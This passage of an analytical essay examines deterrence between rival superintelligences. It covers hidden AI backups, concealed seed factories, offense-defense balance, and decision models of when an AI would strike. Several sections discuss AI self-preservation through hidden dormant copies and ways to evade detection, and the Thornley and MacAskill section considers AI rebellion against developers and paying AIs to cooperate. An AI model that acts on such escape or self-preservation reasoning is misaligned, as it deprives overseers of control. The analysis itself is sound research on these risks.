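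The best experimental evidence against the deceivers comes from RAND, where Geist also works. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined American forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. They tested attacks on a simple image classifier that was right 73% of the time. An attack designed with full knowledge of the classifier cut its accuracy to 8%, and one designed without any knowledge of it cut its accuracy to 18%.

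Those attacks changed the images themselves. A real enemy would usually have to paint or stick patterns on the object, which the RAND team judged difficult and often less effective than ordinary camouflage. The team also concluded that combining sensors reduces the danger further. It expects that after spotting a trick, the searching side would need days to weeks to develop a software fix and only hours to install it. But the study covered only attempts to hide an object and left decoys for later work, so it doesn't settle the base-rate problem. It also didn't involve anything like a superintelligence on either side.

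The dispute depends partly on whether the defender can find disguises that fool every sensor at once and how quickly each side learns. An attacker with months to study a disguise will probably find some difference between real and fake, but its training data will become outdated if the defender changes the disguise every week. Espionage could defeat even a good disguise, because a spy with access to the deception plan would know which trucks are real. Winter-Levy mentions that AI might help a state hack the systems a rival uses to track the rival's own submarines.

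If both sides have equally capable systems, the defender probably has the advantage, because it needs only a few of its forces to survive, while the attacker must find all of them. RAND researchers seem to expect deception to be useful in ordinary war as well. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI in operations built on mass and deception.

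### Backups, dormant copies and seed factories

A superintelligence could hide copies of itself as well as weapons. A system with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive smaller than a phone. When switched off, the drive produces no heat, needs no supplies and sends no messages.

Encryption would stop a rival from reading a drive it found, but not from destroying the drive. The investment firm Pebblebed says that serious people are mostly not worried about strong AI defeating cryptography, because the mathematics behind it is so strong. That is probably right about well-designed systems, though nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind common encryption methods are hard to solve.

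The defender also has to keep the key somewhere. If it is stored at headquarters, it may be lost when headquarters is, and a rival that captures the drive will also get any key stored beside it. The defender could split the key into ten pieces kept in different places, so that any four restore it, but then a rival that captures four pieces can restore it too.

A dormant copy can't retaliate until something detects the attack, starts the copy and gives it computers, electricity and a means of doing harm. Listening for a public radio broadcast doesn't reveal the listener's position, but transmitting may. Once running, the copy might attack the rival's networks or take command of surviving weapons. If it can do neither, it has survived the attack but can't retaliate. A state with missile submarines hardly needs such a copy for deterrence. An autonomous superintelligence might value one mainly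 as insurance against its own destruction, which would also make it less deterred by the threat of retaliation.

A seed factory, a small automated plant that can build larger ones, would supply the missing industry. No one has built one that can reproduce all its own parts, including computer chips. It would be much harder to hide than a drive because it needs tons of equipment, raw materials and a steady supply of energy, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat.

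An underground plant running at one megawatt gives off about as much heat as 15 square kilometers of land releases naturally. Rock conducts heat so slowly that warmth from 100 meters down would take centuries to reach the surface, but the cavern would keep getting hotter. The plant would have to run slowly or pump the heat somewhere such as a river, where a rival could look for it. It might be better to disguise the plant as an ordinary factory, among thousands of others, with a normal electricity bill. Digging the cavern would also leave spoil heaps, purchase orders and workers who remember the job. A future superintelligence could search decades of old satellite images for signs of the digging, so the hiding place has to survive detection methods that didn't exist when the defender built it.

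Far from the Sun, there is more room to hide a factory but less natural heat to mask its own. Near the Earth's orbit, a dark asteroid one kilometer across absorbs about a gigawatt of sunlight and radiates it again as heat, so a one-megawatt factory adds only 0.1%. At Neptune's distance, where sunlight is 900 times weaker, the same factory would nearly double the asteroid's heat. The greater distance from the rival's telescopes would make that heat harder to detect, but the rival could have tracked the spacecraft from launch.

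Retaliation from a factory hidden as far away as Neptune would be slow. Voyager 2 took 12 years to get there, and the factory would then need time to grow. If it starts with 100 tons of machinery and doubles every six months, it reaches about 100 million tons in ten years. A victorious attacker that starts with a million times as much machinery and doubles at the same rate stays a million times larger. The factory might still do serious damage without defeating the attacker, but the attacker would have had a decade to prepare.

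### Could an attacker find every backup?

In an openly speculative essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous A. Nobody argues that an AGI attacking another would wait until it had access to every backup, deduce the hidden ones by predictive modeling, and destroy them all at once, using drones or hacked robots for those with no network connection. The writer concedes that encrypted copies might lie dormant undetected, but expects the victor to suppress them over time.

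Waiting for a complete list makes sense only if the attacker can tell when the list is complete. It could estimate the total number of backups using ecologists' method for counting fish. Suppose two independent searches each find 90 backups, and 81 turn up in both. The estimated total is 90 × 90 / 81, or 100. Together the searches have found 99, so about one is missing. But the method assumes that every backup is equally easy to find. If another five are in places that neither search could cover, the estimate is still 100 although the true number is 105.

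Modeling the defender helps an attacker only if the defender's choices follow a pattern. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that tiny uncertainties in a chaotic system can grow until no intelligence can predict its motion. A defender can use this by choosing hiding places with a physical random process. If it picks one of a million equally good places at random and deletes the record, even an attacker with a perfect model of its mind has only a one-in-a-million chance of guessing the right place. The attacker would do better to look for traces of the delivery to the hiding place.

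A rival that captures one unencrypted copy of an AI can run it repeatedly and watch where it chooses to hide things, which isn't possible with a submarine. Because the other copies reason in the same way, one capture might expose many of them, just as a flaw shared by many missiles can defeat a large force. Choosing hiding places at random and encrypting the copies both reduce this danger. Making more copies helps only if capturing one doesn't reveal where the rest are.

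Taken literally, the claim is implausible against a competent defender that began hiding copies before the attacker could watch everything it did. It is easier to believe a weaker version, in which an attacker might find every computing center and factory that could support prompt retaliation, leave a few drives buried, and then watch for anyone trying to build the industry needed to use them. The essay points out that the survivor would have to spend most of its intelligence on staying hidden while the victor grew stronger.

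### Proving that a hidden reserve exists

A reserve can't deter a rival that doesn't know it exists, but evidence of it may help the rival search. Submarines largely avoid this dilemma because rivals can count them in port but can't easily find them at sea. Secret copies of an AI have no equivalent of a port where rivals could count them. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with military AI today, where opacity and the incentives for secrecy make it especially hard to signal a capability by displaying it.

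Even a slight suspicion that the defender has a hidden reserve may be enough to deter a rival. In the earlier formula, an attacker with a 99% chance of a clean strike needs a prize of about 2 to justify attacking. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that it has overlooked a reserve able to inflict the full retaliation of 100, the prize has to be about 13. Merely announcing a reserve adds little to the suspicion, since a defender without one would make the same announcement. The rival's suspicion should depend on how easily the defender could have built the reserve. It should assume that backup copies exist, because they take almost no resources to make, but it has good reason to doubt that there is a secret factory, even though a factory would be the greater threat.

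A defender could reduce the doubt through partial disclosure, such as revealing one hidden site and then abandoning it. This would prove that it can hide such sites, but it would also show the rival how.

Cryptography lets a defender give its rival strong evidence that most of its sites are real while revealing only a few of them. The defender lists 100 sites, adds a long random number to each entry, and publishes a digital fingerprint of every entry. The fingerprints don't reveal the locations, but they prevent the defender from changing the list later. The rival then picks ten entries at random, the defender reveals them, and inspectors visit. If half the sites were fake, the chance that all ten would be real is about 1 in 1,700. Without the random numbers, a computer could divide the Earth's land into 1.5 trillion ten-meter squares, test a billion a second, and match every fingerprint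 to its location in about 25 minutes.

The defender gives up ten sites this way, and what the inspectors learn may help the rival find the other 90. The evidence also goes out of date, because a site that existed in spring may be gone by autumn.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a mathematical statement is true without revealing why. The defender could use one to prove that it has a file that matches a published fingerprint and passes some test of ability. It couldn't prove this way that a second copy lies at the bottom of a mine, because the copy's location isn't a mathematical statement. A running copy could answer the rival's questions, but the timing would reveal how far away it could be. Signals can't travel faster than light, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds of the question comes from within 300 kilometers of the sender. The copy can delay its answers to hide the distance,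 but then the rival can't tell whether they come from a hidden copy or from the defender's main data center.

Two superintelligences might jointly design a sealed inspector that visits a site, reports only yes or no, and then destroys its own memory. Each would have to be sure the other hadn't tampered with it. Geist and Blumenthal doubt that even sincere attempts at transparency would work in a world of very good deception, since neither side could rule out that what it was shown had been staged. They expect more vigilance and spending as a result. A rival that can't inspect a hidden force also can't tell whether its owner is saving it for retaliation or preparing to strike first.

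## Attack and defense once technology has matured

Much of the danger to hidden forces is that an attacker may finish its sensors before the defender finishes its new submarines. At technological maturity, when civilizations have developed nearly everything that physics allows, neither rival can hope to invent a better sensor or shield. The outcome then depends on the resources that attack and defense physically require. Nobody can measure those requirements today, so the evidence is formal theory and extrapolation from known physics.

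### Three possible worlds

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defense. If it takes $3 million of attack to beat $1 million of defense, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the balance is always specific to an objective and a form of conflict. For deterrence, the two objectives that matter are destroying what the rival values and destroying the forces it would retaliate with.

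If each side can protect what it values with few resources, both attacks and retaliation would fail. Deterrence by punishment would hardly matter, because neither side would need to threaten retaliation to stay safe.

Suppose instead that cities and factories are easy to destroy but retaliatory forces are hard to find. Each side can then ruin the other, but neither can prevent retaliation. Only this case resembles mutually assured destruction. If the retaliatory forces are also easy to destroy, whoever strikes first wins, so a side that fears an attack has good reason to strike first.

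Rivals may not stay in one of these worlds. A shield would make both sides safe once both had it, but whichever side finished first could attack without fear of retaliation until the other caught up.

### More spending can favor the defender

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Take a program with $N$ flaws. The attacker finds $A$ of them, and the defender finds and fixes $D$. If the two searches are independent, the average number of flaws the attacker can use is

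$$E[S] = \min(N,A)\cdot\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each find some of them at random. If each finds one, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average, because the defender has probably found and fixed a different one. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5 on average. The average falls to 0.9 when each finds nine, and to zero when each finds all ten. A defender that has fixed all ten is safe even from an attacker with a hundred times its budget, because there are no more flaws to find.

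But the search has to be almost complete. In a system with 1,000 flaws, if each side finds 990, about ten remain usable, and the attacker may need only one. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but developers today add them all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defense to have a decisive advantage only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws faster than new ones appear. That seems more likely at maturity, when there is less reason to keep rewriting software. Two superintelligences using similar methods would also tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender because it will have fixed them. Organizations that lag in defense, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) considers, could stay exposed long after the best defenders are safe.

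The invasion model works in much the same way. Suppose the border has ten crossing points, each with room for one unit of troops, and the attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The attacker can mass its troops, while the defender, who doesn't know where the attack will come, spreads them evenly. If each side has two units, the attacker gets 1.2 units across. If each side has five, it gets none across, because the defender is now strong enough at every point to stop it.

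In missile defense, by contrast, more missiles get through as both sides' forces grow. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and each has a 90% chance of stopping its target, an average of 10 out of 100 missiles get through, and 100 out of 1,000. The defender can't prevent this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe had a warship in mind, which is in more danger as the number rises. But a state that relies on retaliation benefits, because a larger surviving force gets more warheads through even if the defense grows in proportion. Defensive drones might do better than interceptors, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a saturated defense with drones plausible, though far from certain.

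### War between galaxies

*Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (Millidge, 2025) makes the fullest case that defense would take few resources once technology has matured. Millidge, who notes that he isn't a physicist, imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each side is a single civilization that controls its galaxy and can use the galaxy's whole energy output. The two are about equally strong, and nothing travels faster than light. Their weapons are beams, projectiles and invasion ships.

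A laser attack gives no warning because the light that would reveal it arrives with the beam. Millidge supposes that collectors around many stars fire lasers together and deliver $10^{35}$ watts to a spot a few hundred kilometers in radius. He estimates that blowing the Earth apart takes $10^{32}$ joules and says the beam would supply this in 10 microseconds. At that power it would actually take a thousandth of a second, which is a hundred times longer, but the Earth would still be destroyed. Delivering the energy in 10 microseconds would require about $10^{37}$ watts, roughly the light output of all the stars in the Milky Way.

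He also makes the laser too small. Light spreads as it travels, and the beam from an emitter "thousands of kilometers across" would be millions of kilometers wide when it reached the other galaxy. To keep a beam of visible light within 300 kilometers, the emitter has to be about 50 million kilometers wide, a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous online critique, raises this objection but gives a width of 100 billion to a trillion kilometers, which would suit microwaves better than visible light. A swarm of emitters around a star could easily span 50 million kilometers, so the larger size doesn't rule out the weapon.

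Aiming the beam is harder. An attacker in Andromeda sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit. But if a habitat changes its speed by one meter per second just after the light the attacker sees has left it, it will be about 160 billion kilometers from where the attacker expects it when the beam arrives. The attacker could widen the beam to cover everywhere the habitat might be. Spread over that circle, $10^{35}$ watts is still about 900 times as intense as sunlight on Earth, enough to melt most things. If the habitat changes its speed by 100 meters per second instead, the circle has 10,000 times the area and the beam is weaker than sunlight. Millidge is therefore right that modest, random movement defeats the beam, but a change of one meter per second wouldn't be enough.

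To hit moving targets, the attacker would need projectiles that can steer. At 90% of the speed of light, each kilogram of the projectile carries as much energy as 28 megatons of TNT. The projectile can search for a target during the last tens of thousands of years of its flight and home in on it. But it travels slower than light, so a defender that sees the launch has about 280,000 years to prepare (Millidge rounds this to 250,000).

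Because space is so empty, the defender can make the projectile miss with a slight push instead of destroying it. Lasers can heat one side so that escaping vapor pushes it off course, and they can also blind its sensors. The anonymous critique doubts that deflection takes so little energy and estimates that pushing a million-ton projectile sideways at 25 meters per second takes $10^{20}$ joules. Even then, the defender has an enormous advantage, because launching the same projectile takes about $10^{26}$ joules, a million times as much. The projectile can steer back, but only as far as the fuel it carries allows.

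An invasion ship also has to stop. Suppose it arrives at 90% of light speed and brakes with a rocket whose exhaust leaves at 10% of light speed. For every ton that comes to rest, the attacker must send about 2.5 million tons, nearly all of it fuel. At half the speed of light the figure falls to 243 tons, but the voyage takes five million years. The exhaust also points at the defender, and Millidge expects the braking to be visible for thousands of years. According to the critique, a ship could brake without fuel by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas between galaxies. This would avoid most of the extra mass, but the magnetic sail would glow, which could also reveal the ship.

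Millidge's careful defender would take its stars apart for fuel and live in billions of habitats on random orbits. It would surround itself with sensors and lasers, and keep idle industry on obscure orbits to replace losses. Attacking it would be like "trying to punch holes in a fog." Spreading out doesn't reduce the defender's total waste heat, as the critique points out, but a habitat's heat only shows where the habitat used to be.

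A civilization that disperses gives up energy and also speed of thought, because a mind thinks fastest when its parts are close together. It has to disperse before it sees a threat, because a beam arrives without warning. If both sides disperse anyway, neither can do much damage to the other, whether by striking first or by retaliating. Millidge still recommends keeping a second-strike capability, so that an attacker has to use more resources. He admits that a hostile civilization could bombard a dispersed one indefinitely if it didn't mind the waste.

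### Late warnings, fixed planets and copies

The target's warning time is the gap between the arrival of light from the launch and the arrival of the projectile. This gap is shorter when the rivals are closer together or the projectile is faster.

| Distance between the rivals | Age of the attacker's information when a beam lands | Drift of a target that changed speed by 1 m/s | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
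|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to Moon, 1.3 light-seconds | 2.6 seconds | 2.6 meters | 0.14 seconds |
| Earth to Mars, about 10 light-minutes | 20 minutes | 1.2 kilometers | 67 seconds |
| Nearest star, 4.2 light-years | 8.4 years | 265,000 kilometers | 6 months |
| Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 160 billion kilometers | 280,000 years |

A projectile at 99% of light speed gives one-eleventh the warning of one at 90% and takes only about five times the energy to launch. The defender gets the full warning only if it notices the launch. If it first detects the projectile one light-hour away, it has less than seven minutes at 90% of light speed and 36 seconds at 99%. Sensors farther out help only if the defender has weapons near them or their message reaches home in time to act.

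The defender's resource advantage against projectiles depends on detecting them early. Millidge thinks detection favors the defender, since a large, fast-moving object is very unusual in intergalactic space. But the attacker can make its projectiles harder to detect by chilling them and beaming their waste heat away from the target, and Millidge grants that the defender's advantage isn't guaranteed.

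A planet is vulnerable even with a long warning, because it can't move out of the way. Millidge accepts this and concludes that humanity is vulnerable, since everything it has is on one planet. His case for defense applies to civilizations that have already dispersed.

Self-replicating attackers threaten the cost ratio more directly. In the critique's scenario, a single probe arrives intact and builds thousands of easily made projectiles from local material. The attacker has to supply only the probe, while the defender has to deal with everything it makes. If each probe has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting through, at least one of ten billion almost certainly will. The defender must then find it before it has grown much, anywhere in the galaxy, while still under bombardment. Millidge expects a defender with monitors everywhere to detect the heat from a growing factory easily in peacetime.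 He places replicating probes later in an attack, after beams and projectiles have damaged the monitors. The million-to-one ratio for stopping projectiles has little bearing on this stage, since an attacker wins it by evading the search rather than by sending more mass.

Another objection in the critique is that assuming two equal rivals makes the conclusion circular. It doesn't, because equal rivals could still face a world in which attack takes few resources. But the assumption does limit the result, since a large difference in age or resources is probably normal between civilizations that arose separately. If the energy estimates are right, a brute-force attack on projectile defenses would need an advantage of thousands or millions to one. An attacker with a better way of evading detection might need a much smaller advantage.

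### Sandberg's answer

In 80,000 Hours' *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg, who was then studying the far future at Oxford, says he thinks the balance between attack and defense changes with scale. Lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous in Earth orbit because everything is close together, while a rival on Mars has months to move out of a missile's way. As interstellar travel improves, whole solar systems become easy to reach again, but across a galaxy the delays may make war impractical. On the largest scales, the expansion of the universe eventually separates everyone permanently, so even a weapon that destroyed the vacuum itself couldn't reach everything.

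The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled an argument by the essayist Gwern that someone could secretly plan an attack and fling an object at a planet too fast for anyone to react. In *Colder War*, Gwern writes that a first strike was so tempting early in the Cold War because the attacker could hit everywhere at once, each blow was devastating, nobody could defend against it, and the victim wouldn't see it coming in time to retaliate.

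Sandberg agreed that such an attack could devastate a planet, and added that lasers around a star could boil a planet many light-years away. But he replied that these attacks only work if the target is where the attacker expects it to be. A habitat that has drifted 100 meters might escape a projectile, and a freely moving spacecraft would be nearly impossible to hit. This answers Gwern's argument for anyone who has moved off planets, provided the projectile can't steer. Sandberg conceded that a homing missile or inside information could still be a problem, and he hasn't worked out what the best possible missile would be. Dust may limit its speed, since near the speed of light a single grain hits like a small nuclear explosive.

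He worries more about weapons that rely on information. An attacker that knows exactly where a target is needs little energy to destroy it, and one that knows how the target thinks might persuade it to surrender. Distance offers little protection against a computer virus sent by radio. Millidge leaves cyberattack out of his analysis because he expects it to favor mature defenders too. The Garfinkel and Dafoe model gives some support for this, but only for defenders that have found nearly all the flaws in their systems.

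### Scorched earth

A defender that can't hold its territory may still be able to make it worthless, as retreating armies have done for centuries by burning crops and bridges. Ćirković applies this idea to interstellar war in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Phil Torres's argument that settling space would lead to endless conflict. Desperate defenders could destroy everything in their system except the star, so an attacker couldn't profit from plunder. An attacker that wanted stars could instead take undefended ones, since billions would remain even if civilizations had claimed 99% of the galaxy.

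Scorched earth deters by denying the attacker the prize, so it can work even against an attacker that has nothing to fear from retaliation. If the defender can ruin 90% of the prize, the prize has to be ten times as large to justify the attack. In the earlier formula, an attacker with a 99% chance of success would need a prize of about 20 instead of 2. But if conquest takes few resources, the defender has to be able to ruin nearly everything. When conquest uses resources worth 1% of the territory's value, the defender has to ruin more than 99% of that value.

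Raw material is also hard to ruin. The Sun gives off enough energy in about a week to blow the Earth apart, but the rubble would still contain all the iron and silicon, in a form that is easier to mine. Throwing that rubble out of the solar system would take about three months of the Sun's entire output, even at perfect efficiency. Factories, computers and stored fuel are much easier to destroy. The threat is therefore stronger against an attacker that wants a working economy soon than against one willing to wait and rebuild from raw material.

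A defender that expects to lose everything gives up little by carrying out its deterrent threat. If the attacker offers to leave it a share, the defender has something to lose again, and the threat becomes less believable.

An attacker that wants its rival's resources gone is not deterred by scorched earth or by the large amount of resources that conquest would take. Sandberg gives the example of a civilization that cares only about reducing suffering and believes its neighbor is causing a lot of it. If the neighbor burned its own resources, the attacker would get what it wanted. By contrast, Millidge argues that an AI that only wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would leave its neighbors alone, because a war would consume more material than it gained. He doesn't estimate the resources needed to conquer a galaxy, so this conclusion depends on his general argument that defense takes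 far fewer resources than attack.

### Two rivals on one planet

Two superintelligences built on Earth would not be separated by such distances. A signal can reach the other side of the planet in less than a tenth of a second, and missiles can reach it in under an hour. Ćirković argues against Torres that aggressors could reach their opponents far more easily on Earth than across thousands of light-years. Moving to the Moon would hardly help, since even a target that accelerated constantly at a tenth of Earth's gravity would be only about three meters from its predicted position when a laser beam arrived. At ten light-minutes, the same acceleration would move it about 700 kilometers, but few habitats could sustain that acceleration for long.

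Slower weapons give defenders more time to respond. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* argues that asteroids and comets would be poor weapons for most states. Anyone able to aim an asteroid must already know how to deflect one, and the defender only has to make it miss. Natural asteroids also move slowly enough, and across great enough distances, that a watchful defender could see one coming.

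On a single planet, a retaliatory force must rely on concealment, hardening and numbers to survive. If two matched rivals can each keep some forces hidden, and missiles remain easier to launch than to stop, their situation probably resembles mutually assured destruction. If one rival can find all of the other's forces, the other has nowhere distant to rebuild after an attack.

Sandberg thinks it is hard for several hostile parties to share a solar system. Millidge expects any wars over a galaxy to come early, while the rivals are still settling it, and to end quickly. A superintelligence could improve its position by moving copies of itself and industry outward, but its rival could still reach whatever it left on Earth.

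## Whether retaliation would hurt an AI enough to deter it

Forces that survive an attack deter only if the damage they can do matters to the attacker. Human governments usually fear losing their citizens and cities. An autonomous superintelligence has no citizens and may keep copies of itself elsewhere, so it is less obvious how much retaliation would hurt it. That depends on its goals. The simplest goal to analyze is acquiring resources, meaning energy, matter and the machinery to use them.

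### When even a certain victory isn't worth it

Suppose an agent has resource-linear utility, so it values each further unit of resources as much as the last. It holds a share $s$ of all resources. If it attacks, it wins everything with probability $p$ and otherwise loses everything, and retaliation destroys a fraction $r$ of its winnings. Waiting is worth $s$ and attacking is worth $p(1-r)$ on average, so it attacks when

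$$p(1-r) > s$$

Between equal rivals, $s$ is 0.5. Without retaliation, the agent attacks whenever its chance of winning is better than even. If retaliation would destroy 25% of its winnings, it needs a 67% chance, and if retaliation would destroy 40%, it needs an 83% chance. Once retaliation would destroy half, even a certain victory leaves the agent no better off than before, so a risk-neutral agent can still be deterred.

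Only the average damage matters to this agent, so a 50% chance of losing everything to retaliation deters it exactly as much as a certain loss of half. The earlier threshold formula included retaliation only after a failed strike, but here retaliation also reduces the gains from a successful one. A hidden force can therefore deter a strike even if it is too weak to save its owner.

Like the earlier formula, this condition treats waiting as safe. If the agent instead thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival will attack and take everything, waiting is worth only 0.4, and retaliation has to destroy 60% of the winnings to deter an attack that is certain to win.

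### Attitudes to risk

Most people would rather have half a fortune for certain than a coin flip for all of it. A utility function $u$ can represent this by rising more slowly as resources grow. The agent then attacks when $p\,u(1-r) + (1-p)\,u(0) > u(s)$. With equal rivals, four kinds of agent need very different chances of winning:

| Utility of a share $x$ | Chance of winning needed, no retaliation | Chance needed if retaliation destroys a quarter |
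|---|---|---|
| Linear, $x$ | 50% | 67% |
| Square root, $\sqrt{x}$ | 71% | 82% |
| Bounded, $1-e^{-10x}$ | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Convex, $x^2$ | 25% | 44% |

The bounded agent gets 63% of its maximum possible utility from the first tenth of the world's resources, so it has little to gain from taking its rival's half and much to lose. The threat of retaliation barely changes its threshold for attacking, because the risk of losing the war already deters it. The convex agent gets only a quarter of its maximum possible utility from half the resources. An agent might have such preferences if its project needs nearly all the world's resources, or if it expects a final war that only the larger side will survive.

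If victory is certain and retaliation is certain to destroy half, all four agents are indifferent between attacking and not attacking, because they disagree only about risk and there is none. They differ again if retaliation could either destroy everything or fail completely. To deter an agent that is sure of winning, the chance of total destruction then has to be 75% for the convex agent, 50% for the linear one and 29% for the square-root one. For the bounded agent, less than 1% is enough.

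### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

The square-root agent is cautious, but its utility never stops rising, so it will accept almost any odds for a big enough prize. It would give up a certain 100 units for a one-in-a-thousand chance of anything over 100 million. A linear agent would do so for anything over 100,000. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) uses this to argue for giving AI systems bounded utility. Without an upper limit on utility, a large enough payoff from rebellion would outweigh whatever humans offered for cooperation, however unlikely the rebellion was to succeed.

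In the classic St. Petersburg game, a bank tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, and a resource-linear agent would pay everything it owns to play. People typically offer a small sum. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested 28 language models on the game in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026), and warn that a cautious-looking answer doesn't show that a model handles risk the way people do.

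Enormous prizes weaken deterrence mainly when an agent expects peace to shut it out of them. An agent with unbounded utility might then start a war it expects to lose. For example, if its utility is linear in the number of stars it controls and peace would confine it to one star, it would attack for a one-in-a-billion chance of controlling the Milky Way's 100 billion or more, because that gamble is worth at least 100 stars on average. If two equal rivals instead expect to divide the galaxy between them eventually, peace is worth half the galaxy to each, and the galaxy's size no longer affects whether attacking is worthwhile.

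By the same arithmetic, a barely credible threat could sway an unbounded agent if the threatened loss were large enough, and so could a barely credible promise of a large enough gain. The agent's behavior would depend on its estimates of tiny probabilities, which a rival would find hard to guess and neither side could check.

### Recovering from a 99% loss

Damage that would destroy a human state might only delay a machine economy. If industry doubles every year, it recovers from a 99% loss in 6.6 years and from a 99.9% loss in ten. A patient agent would therefore measure $r$ against everything it hopes to gain in the long run rather than against the factories it has at the time of the attack.

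Suppose an AI wants to settle as many galaxies as it can. A spacecraft leaving now could reach galaxies up to about 16 billion light-years away, and the expansion of the universe shrinks that distance by about one light-year every year. A one-year delay would therefore put about one in five billion of those galaxies out of reach. Recovering from a 99% loss would delay the AI long enough to lose about one in 800 million, which is far too little to deter it.

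A less patient agent would mind the delay more. Suppose that the agent values any outcome somewhat less for each year it has to wait:

| Value lost per year of waiting | Cost of a 6.6-year delay ($r$) | Chance of winning needed between equals |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 6% | 53% |
| 5% | 29% | 70% |
| 10% | 50% | Even certainty isn't enough |

To deter the agent that loses 1% a year, retaliation would have to set it back by 69 years, or 69 doublings. A single blow could do this only by destroying practically everything, leaving less than 0.2 milligrams of a hundred billion tons of machinery.

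Some people conclude that an AI could accept losing 99% of its own side as long as it destroyed its enemy completely, because the surviving 1% would restore lost copies from backup, rebuild, and expand unopposed. Governments that want their citizens alive can't reason this way, so the argument mostly concerns autonomous superintelligences. It also depends on several assumptions about the world after the war.

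If retaliation cut an attacker's industry to 1% of its size, recovery would take about 6.6 doublings, but the surviving industry may be unable to grow if whole kinds of plant are gone. Suppose it needs 1,000 kinds of plant, and each plant independently has a 99% chance of being destroyed. With 100 plants of each kind, about 366 kinds would disappear entirely. With 1,000 of each, there is a 96% chance that at least one of every kind survives. A superintelligence would know how to rebuild the missing plants but might have to do it with much cruder tools. If that stretched the doubling time to ten years, recovery would take 66 years. The defender can also slow recovery by aiming at the rarest plants, such as chip factories, though an attacker that planned ahead would have hidden spares.

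The argument also leaves out third parties. Suppose two rivals each hold 45% of all resources and a bystander holds the other 10%. One rival destroys the other but loses 99% of its own industry to retaliation. It now has 0.45%, and the bystander is 22 times as large. If both grow at the same rate, the victor will end up with about 4% of everything, down from 45%. Patience doesn't help the victor, because waiting for its industry to recover doesn't restore its lead over the bystander.

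The victor also can't rebuild freely if the attacks continue. Industry that doubles every year stops growing if a hidden reserve destroys half of it every year. If the reserve destroys a quarter, growth slows to 50% a year and recovery takes about 11 years. But a reserve with a fixed stock of weapons only postpones the recovery, which hardly matters to a patient agent. The reserve would need its own production to keep up the attacks, and its factories would be much harder to hide than its weapons.

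Finally, the enemy must be completely eliminated. If both sides can rebuild, the outcome depends on how much each has left relative to the other. Suppose two rivals start out equal, and a first strike leaves the victim with 0.1% of its industry while retaliation leaves the attacker with 1%. If both then grow at the same rate, the attacker will eventually hold 91% of everything, up from half. If both are left with 1%, the attacker ends up with half again. So to deter a patient rival of equal size, a defender must be able to do roughly as much proportional damage as it would suffer, which is much harder than destroying a few cities.

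### Paying an AI to keep the peace

Rivals could also be easier to deter if their developers had trained them to be cautious. Thornley and MacAskill argue for such training, although their concern is an AI that might rebel against its developers. They propose paying the AI to cooperate so that it has something to lose. Without such caution, an AI that values resources linearly and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe would need an offer of more than half the universe. That would be ruinous for humans, and the AI might not believe the offer.

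They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means that an agent makes the same choices between gambles however rich it is. The utility function is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where $w$ is the agent's wealth in dollars and a larger $\alpha$ means more caution. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that humans have a 51% chance of honoring their offer. It will cooperate for about $394, which at a 10% yearly discount rate comes to roughly ten cents a day. If $\alpha$ is 10,000 times smaller, the price rises to $3.94 million, still a bargain for a superintelligence's work. An AI like this cares mainly about which option is more likely to pay, so any deal becomes possible once it trusts the payment more than its own chances of winning.

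This caution would also apply in a standoff. An AI with $\alpha$ at 0.01 that already has a secure $800 gets 99.97% of its maximum possible utility, so it would risk that money only if it were more than 99.97% sure of victory. Thornley and MacAskill concede that an extremely powerful AI might be that confident about defeating humans. It would have much less reason to be confident about defeating another superintelligence, so their proposal may work better between rival superintelligences than between an AI and humans.

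But a risk-averse AI may still attack out of fear. If waiting is safe, the bounded agent in the table above attacks an equal rival only if it has a 99.3% chance of winning. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival will attack first and leave it with nothing, the threshold falls to about 70%, because above that point attacking is more likely than waiting to leave it with something. Thornley and MacAskill discuss a similar worry, that a risk-averse AI would take over to prevent catastrophes. In their example, the AI faces a 20% risk of catastrophe. A takeover attempt has a 50% chance of success and would remove the risk if it succeeded, so rebelling cuts the risk to 10%. Cooperating leaves the risk at 20%, but the AI has a 51% chance of being paid and can use the money to soften the disaster. The chance of an unsoftened catastrophe is then 9.8%, so the AI cooperates. This reply is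 less reassuring when the catastrophe is the AI's own destruction, because the AI could no longer spend the money.

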